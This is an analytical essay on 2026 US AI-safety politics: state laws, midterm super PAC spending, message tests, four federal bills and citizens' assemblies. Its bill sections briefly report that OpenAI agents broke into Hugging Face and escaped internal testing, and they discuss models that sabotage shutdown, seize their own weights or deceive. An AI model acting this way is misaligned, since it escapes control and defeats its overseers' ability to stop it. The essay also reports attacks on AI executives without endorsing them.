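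Events also fit the LessWrong essay's claims about insiders and companies, but the September surge cannot have caused the statements that came before it. More than 1,000 employees of AI labs had endorsed slower development in July. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says the signers he knows were sincere, and he later resigned from Google over the speed of AI progress. Two days before Coxon's post, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Years of public distrust may have made these statements easier to make, but so may the summer's incidents with AI agents.

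Leicht's doubts about turning attention into good law have held up so far. A voluntary accord, a blocked bill and Sanders's proposed ban followed the surge, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 5. However, less than three months had passed since the surge, and Congress was in recess for much of that time. In early 2026 Leicht correctly predicted deadlock until the midterms. He also predicted a short policy window between the new Congress's first meeting in January 2027 and the start of the presidential primaries late that year. If Congress passes a precise safety law during that window, it will matter to this dispute who prepared the text and whether public pressure got it passed.

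### The democratic objection

Keeping AI policy out of public view leaves people without a say in decisions that could affect whether they have a job or even survive. Leicht says this objection keeps him up at night. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems during their terms and can judge the results afterwards. He wants to give officials a quiet period at least until the run-up to the next presidential election, not to exclude the public permanently.

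Leicht suggests that industry and safety groups use their political spending to discourage politicians from raising the issue. That would let unelected donors decide what voters hear about. Representatives negotiate many laws without much publicity, and voters can punish them later. But voters could hardly judge politicians' records on this issue if donors had paid both parties not to discuss it.

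His answer also assumes there will be time to correct mistakes. If catastrophe could come by the end of the decade, as Coxon warned, an election in 2028 may be too late to fix a bad compromise. Advocates could answer part of the objection by negotiating the details privately while publishing drafts and disclosing their meetings and funders. This would attract some of the public attention that Leicht wants to avoid, but it would let the public see who was deciding.

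### Intimidation and violence

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and reportedly carried a list of AI executives' home addresses. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house. Nobody was hurt. The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman in Indiana who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS," according to jasmi.news.

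The man arrested over the firebomb attack on Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI, which bars its members from illegal activity, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment," Transformer reported. In November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a member of Stop AI, both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Many people outside these groups reacted differently to the firebombing, and some celebrated it on Instagram.

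The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

Jasmi.news does not blame safety advocates for the attacks but argues that violence is a foreseeable result of inflammatory rhetoric. Transformer argues that organizing gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and that if warnings of disaster reliably radicalized people, decades of climate activism would have led to more violence than they did. One man's membership in a chat group cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not show that PauseAI radicalized him, although it does show that access to a peaceful group does not always prevent violence.

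Violence can also damage the cause its perpetrators support. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans. Those were mass protests and riots, so the figures do not apply directly to an attack by one person. But a politician who wants to avoid AI regulation could use such an attack to portray every critic as dangerous. Groups that warn of extinction can reduce this risk by banning members who threaten people, reporting credible threats to the police, and giving frightened supporters something lawful and useful to do.

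## How advocates redirect public concern

People who worry about AI usually worry about jobs, children or electricity bills, and few ask for audits of frontier models. Advocates who think catastrophic risk matters more try to turn that worry into support for rules on frontier developers. They test messages, draft bills before there is much demand for them, spend money on elections, and occasionally bring together randomly selected citizens to study the subject.

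### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method forces people to choose, because they often call every message important when they rate them one at a time.

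Messages about jobs scored highest. The three about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about extinction scored lowest, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of six. Wording also affected the scores. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the average for mental health.

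The test ranks messages against each other, so it does not show how many people even the best one would influence. Participants also did not have to sign a petition or call a legislator. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore cause a lot of worry without leading to many demands on government.

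The researchers expected extinction warnings to fail because people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover hard to imagine. But Jacob Coxon's extinction warning, posted the next year, got enormous attention. Coxon was an insider writing after a summer of real incidents with AI agents, and a line of text in a survey has neither advantage. The survey test is therefore a better guide for campaign leaflets than for insiders' statements.

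Some critics also complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them much more.

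This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public, but the experiments did not study legislative committees. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can work on two bills at once. A committee that spends the spring on extinction risk may have no time left for hiring algorithms.

Neither study shows whether someone who responds to a message about jobs or children will then support rules for frontier models. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against catastrophes. The researchers concede this would not happen automatically and that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans.

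California's SB 1119, the chatbot law named after Adam Raine, gives some support to both the hope and the worry. Its risk assessments and audits cover only companion chatbots and only risks to children. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The state could extend the audits later, which would be easier with trained auditors already at work, but that would require another law.

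To test whether advocates' messages redirect public concern, researchers could randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, children, extinction or an unrelated topic, then ask them all whether they support mandatory testing of frontier models. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. They should also ask about other measures, such as a tax on automation, because a message that raises support for every measure equally has not redirected concern toward testing.

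### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Advocates depend less on voters' views of particular policies if they have a bill ready. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, with the youth group Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

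Supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, both used polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favored the bill, described it as requiring safety tests, and 70% of Californians in its August 2024 poll supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about fines on small startups and orders from state bureaucrats, and found 28% in favor and 46% against. Few respondents are likely to have known much about the bill, so most were probably reacting to the description. The Chamber's description was more misleading, because the bill applied mainly to developers that spend over $100 million training a model, and few small startups do.

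Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also emphasized transparency, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

The tech industry fiercely opposed New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025). The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to be more like California's law.

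| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

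The largest losses from SB 1047 to SB 53 were the audits, the ban on dangerous releases and most of the fines. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on compute to train a model could have been fined $100 million for its first harmful violation. Under SB 53, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which such a company would barely notice.

Advocates kept the requirements for published plans and incident reports, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Outsiders can now compare a company's actions with its published plan, and the state can fine the company for breaking that plan. These laws are useful for finding out about danger but weak at preventing it, because each company writes its own plan and can comply easily by promising little.

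So far, SB 53 has not led California's politicians to treat the problem as solved. Walters (2026) reports in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that Newsom, a likely candidate for president, issued a long report in November 2026 calling for tough oversight of AI, and later said he was willing to call a special session of the legislature. He has little time to call one, because Xavier Becerra succeeds him in January. Walters also points out that Becerra will need income tax from people getting rich on AI stocks to balance the state budget. This gives Becerra a reason not to upset the industry.

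### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, and their campaigns became tests of whether a politician could regulate AI companies and survive politically. Much of the money spent on the campaigns came from super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates.

Leading the Future, the main industry group, wants one set of federal rules instead of many state ones. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and that it had raised more than $140 million by October. The group copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy, in which a similar group spent heavily against skeptical candidates.

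Public First, its main opponent, supports stricter rules and is led by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. About half of the $80 million that its nonprofit arm raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), so voters cannot see where much of the rest came from.

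Anthropic said it gave the money because vast resources were going to groups that opposed AI safeguards. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of "regulatory capture," meaning it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so those duties can do little to protect Anthropic from startups. They might still suit Anthropic better than they suit its large rivals.

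Two smaller groups took a more confrontational approach. Guardrails Alliance, which is supported by tech workers and close to the Democratic Party, campaigned against candidates Leading the Future had backed. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together supported candidates who wanted to regulate AI and data centers.

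Two estimates of total spending both put the advocates of regulation ahead of the industry side, but the amounts differ. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses federal records up to November 6 and counts $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for safety and populist groups. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. These higher figures probably include state races and other costs that the federal records leave out.

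Of the 48 candidates backed by the industry group Leading the Future, 41 won (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two races were still uncalled at the time. These win rates are weak evidence of which group's money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

The races that both sides contested are more informative. Bores lost a New York primary in June by 39% to 35%, even though a Public First group spent about $15 million for him and the industry network spent $8.3 million against him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The industry network may have regretted the victory, since the race mobilized safety donors and angered OpenAI employees, and Brockman then canceled a second donation of $25 million. Wiener won his seat in California with Public First's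 help.

The AI industry's biggest bet in the November election was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two industry groups spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Most other Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

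### What a Democratic wave hides

All five of Guardrails Alliance's targets and all six of Tomorrow Together's lost, but Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, including in states where they rarely compete. If each of the 11 targets had an 85% chance of losing whatever the groups did, and the races were independent, all 11 would lose about 17% of the time. That probability would be higher in a national wave, which moves many races in the same direction.

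A swing away from Republicans cannot explain one result, though dislike of incumbents might. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported, lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him. Public First's record fits the swing better. It did well with Democrats and backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

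Voters also had other priorities. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* acknowledges that more people cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than AI. The center's caution deserves some weight because it wants AI regulation and would benefit from claiming the victory.

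The ads make the results even harder to interpret. One industry ad praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to big pharma, and one from the Anthropic-linked network quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Neither mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had planned this from the start, because ads on subjects voters already care about work better. A candidate who wins with such ads may feel grateful to the donors but has no mandate from voters on AI.

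Democratic candidates ran no ads mentioning data centers from 2020 to 2024, but ran 659 in this cycle, plus 387 attacking big technology companies, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation. Together these ads cost more than $103 million, over twice what the safety and populist groups spent in federal races. Even if AI ads won votes, the party might deserve most of the credit.

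Researchers could isolate an ad's effect by comparing similar neighboring counties in different television markets, only one of which aired the ad. A campaign group could make the effect easier to measure next time by randomly choosing which of its target areas get ads first.

Campaign money may affect legislators more than it affects voters. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Candidates can also disagree with the AI groups that back them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Better evidence will come in 2027, when researchers can check whether the candidates each side supported vote differently from similar members who got no help.

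### A memo on anxiety about data centers

After the election, Guardrails Alliance sent a memo to every Democratic office in Congress. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, the group's director, Shaunna Thomas, described the memo to Holzman as a playbook for channeling anxieties about AI and data centers. It recommends "key narratives," such as the claim that "AI oligarchs" and their political allies are out of step with most of the public. This message is an example of AI populism, which presents AI as something powerful companies impose on ordinary people.

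The group based these narratives on polls and on focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa. Participants were open to using AI themselves but worried about how fast companies were developing it. They objected more to data centers built for AI than to other data centers, which suggests that noise and water are not the only reasons for opposition. They strongly opposed federal preemption of state laws, and some saw Trump's idea of paying communities to accept data centers as a bribe.

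Thomas said participants gave "mixed reviews" of specific policies, so the memo is better evidence for how Democrats should talk about AI than for which policies they should adopt. A legislator could follow its narratives and propose higher taxes on billionaires. Focus group members liked that idea, but it would not make a frontier model safer.

Thomas argued that the public sees slowing data centers as a way to slow AI, and said that how to do that is an open question. But few of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned AI itself. The findings may differ because people in a focus group talk for an hour or more and may connect subjects they would not connect in a short poll. They may also pick up the moderator's ideas.

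The Center for AI Safety also doubts that limits on data centers would prevent a catastrophe, and suggests rules for AI development. If Democrats adopt the memo's message, advocates of such rules will still have to persuade them to support a bill that includes them.

Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance's tactics also worry some Democrats, who say that campaigning against members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

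### Four federal bills

Several such bills were already in Congress or expected soon. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed four main measures, which differ most in the consequences for a company that doesn't comply.

| Bill | Target | Enforcer | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety practices of frontier developers | Commerce Department, with licensed outside assessors | Civil and criminal penalties, and power to suspend development |
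| AI Kill Switch Act | Commercial models that escape control or cause severe harm | Homeland Security Department | Emergency orders, audits and inspections |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and other advanced development until rules exist | A new cabinet-level department | Forced closure of companies and up to 20 years in prison |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | AI agents that work without supervision | None, though a standards agency would write guidance | Guidelines |

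The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closest to what safety specialists have long proposed. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, a weakness that government licensing could reduce. The Commerce Secretary could also halt development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." That power may come too late if officials can prove a risk is imminent only after something has gone wrong. Many Democrats object mainly that the bill would override some state laws, a provision Trahan has since proposed to change.

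Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to maintain several controls rather than a single switch: the ability to cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable some of its abilities or shut it down. Homeland Security could order any of these steps if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down or its unintended conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger.

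The bill covers a system only if its training compute would cost more than $100 million, the company offers it to outside users, and it brings in at least $500 million a year. Read literally, this would exclude a new model that a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents got out. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the compute threshold, released or not.

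A shutdown order also works only while the company controls the model, so it could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The bill tries to address part of this problem by letting officials step in when a model gains unauthorized access to its own weights, before copies spread. Kyler, in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, supports stronger laws but doubts that such safeguards would work on systems capable of deception, and also wants an international treaty.

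Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23 (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Sanders's office argued that companies had promised to stop if AI became too dangerous but had done nothing meaningful to back up that promise (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

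The pause could be long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, and the AI department would also have to write its rules. The bill's definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably qualify, so the department's first decision might be whether to ban products that millions of people use. A definition based on specific dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, would be easier to apply, and the bill includes some of those abilities too.

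The bill addresses the criticism that populist proposals ignore other countries. It would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. It cannot make China agree, but it deals with other countries more fully than the data center moratorium Sanders proposed in March.

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop ways to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. NIST writes standards but does not punish companies, so companies would have to follow its guidance only if a contract or another law required it. On its own, the bill would probably be ineffective against a careless developer. It could still be useful to the other three, because inspectors need a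 standard to apply.

None of the four bills had become law by December 5, and any not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress. Supporters disagree about what will replace them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes gridlock as a real possibility, because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

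The president's veto is the largest obstacle. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to override it, far more than they need to get past a filibuster. In the House they would need 29 even if they held 261 seats, the most that Hashim thought possible the morning after the election. A strong bill therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes in both chambers. Hashim thinks the election defeat might persuade Trump to sign one, but this is speculation about how Trump would react.

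Congress can do some things without the president. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. Hearings cannot force a company to fix a model, but they could give legislators better information for drafting the next bill.

### Asking people after they have studied the subject

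Voters in the focus groups disliked the status quo and were unsure what should replace it. Deliberative methods are designed for that situation. Organizers give a randomly selected group time, information and a chance to argue, instead of recording people's first reactions.

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to about 150 randomly chosen people meet over several weekends, question experts who disagree, and write recommendations. Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens in 2024 to discuss the future of AI in Europe. A group that size can examine a subject carefully, but it measures public opinion poorly because its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

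A deliberative poll measures how a large group's views change. Organizers survey a random sample, send participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then ask the same survey questions again. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held one on how chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's interest in the answers is a reason to check who chose the questions and wrote the briefing material.

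Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues reported a Norwegian deliberative poll in *Knowledge and Support for AI in the Public Sector* (2024). Participants considered whether public agencies should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work program and whom to release on parole. They supported AI more after learning about these uses.

Advocates of strict rules should not assume that better-informed citizens will agree with them. But the poll was about particular government decisions, so its result may not apply to frontier models, where the worst outcomes are more severe and experts disagree more about how likely they are. People could easily become more comfortable with an algorithm in a welfare office but less comfortable with a race to build superintelligence.

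Another weakness of deliberation is that officials can ignore the result. In France, 150 citizens spent months on climate policy after President Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but the government then weakened or dropped many of the proposals. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion, and the government held a referendum in 2018 in which voters approved the change.

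An assembly on the four federal bills could ask its members which duties they would keep after hearing what each one costs and whom it would protect. A congressional committee could make the assembly's main recommendations harder to ignore by promising beforehand to hold a recorded vote on them.
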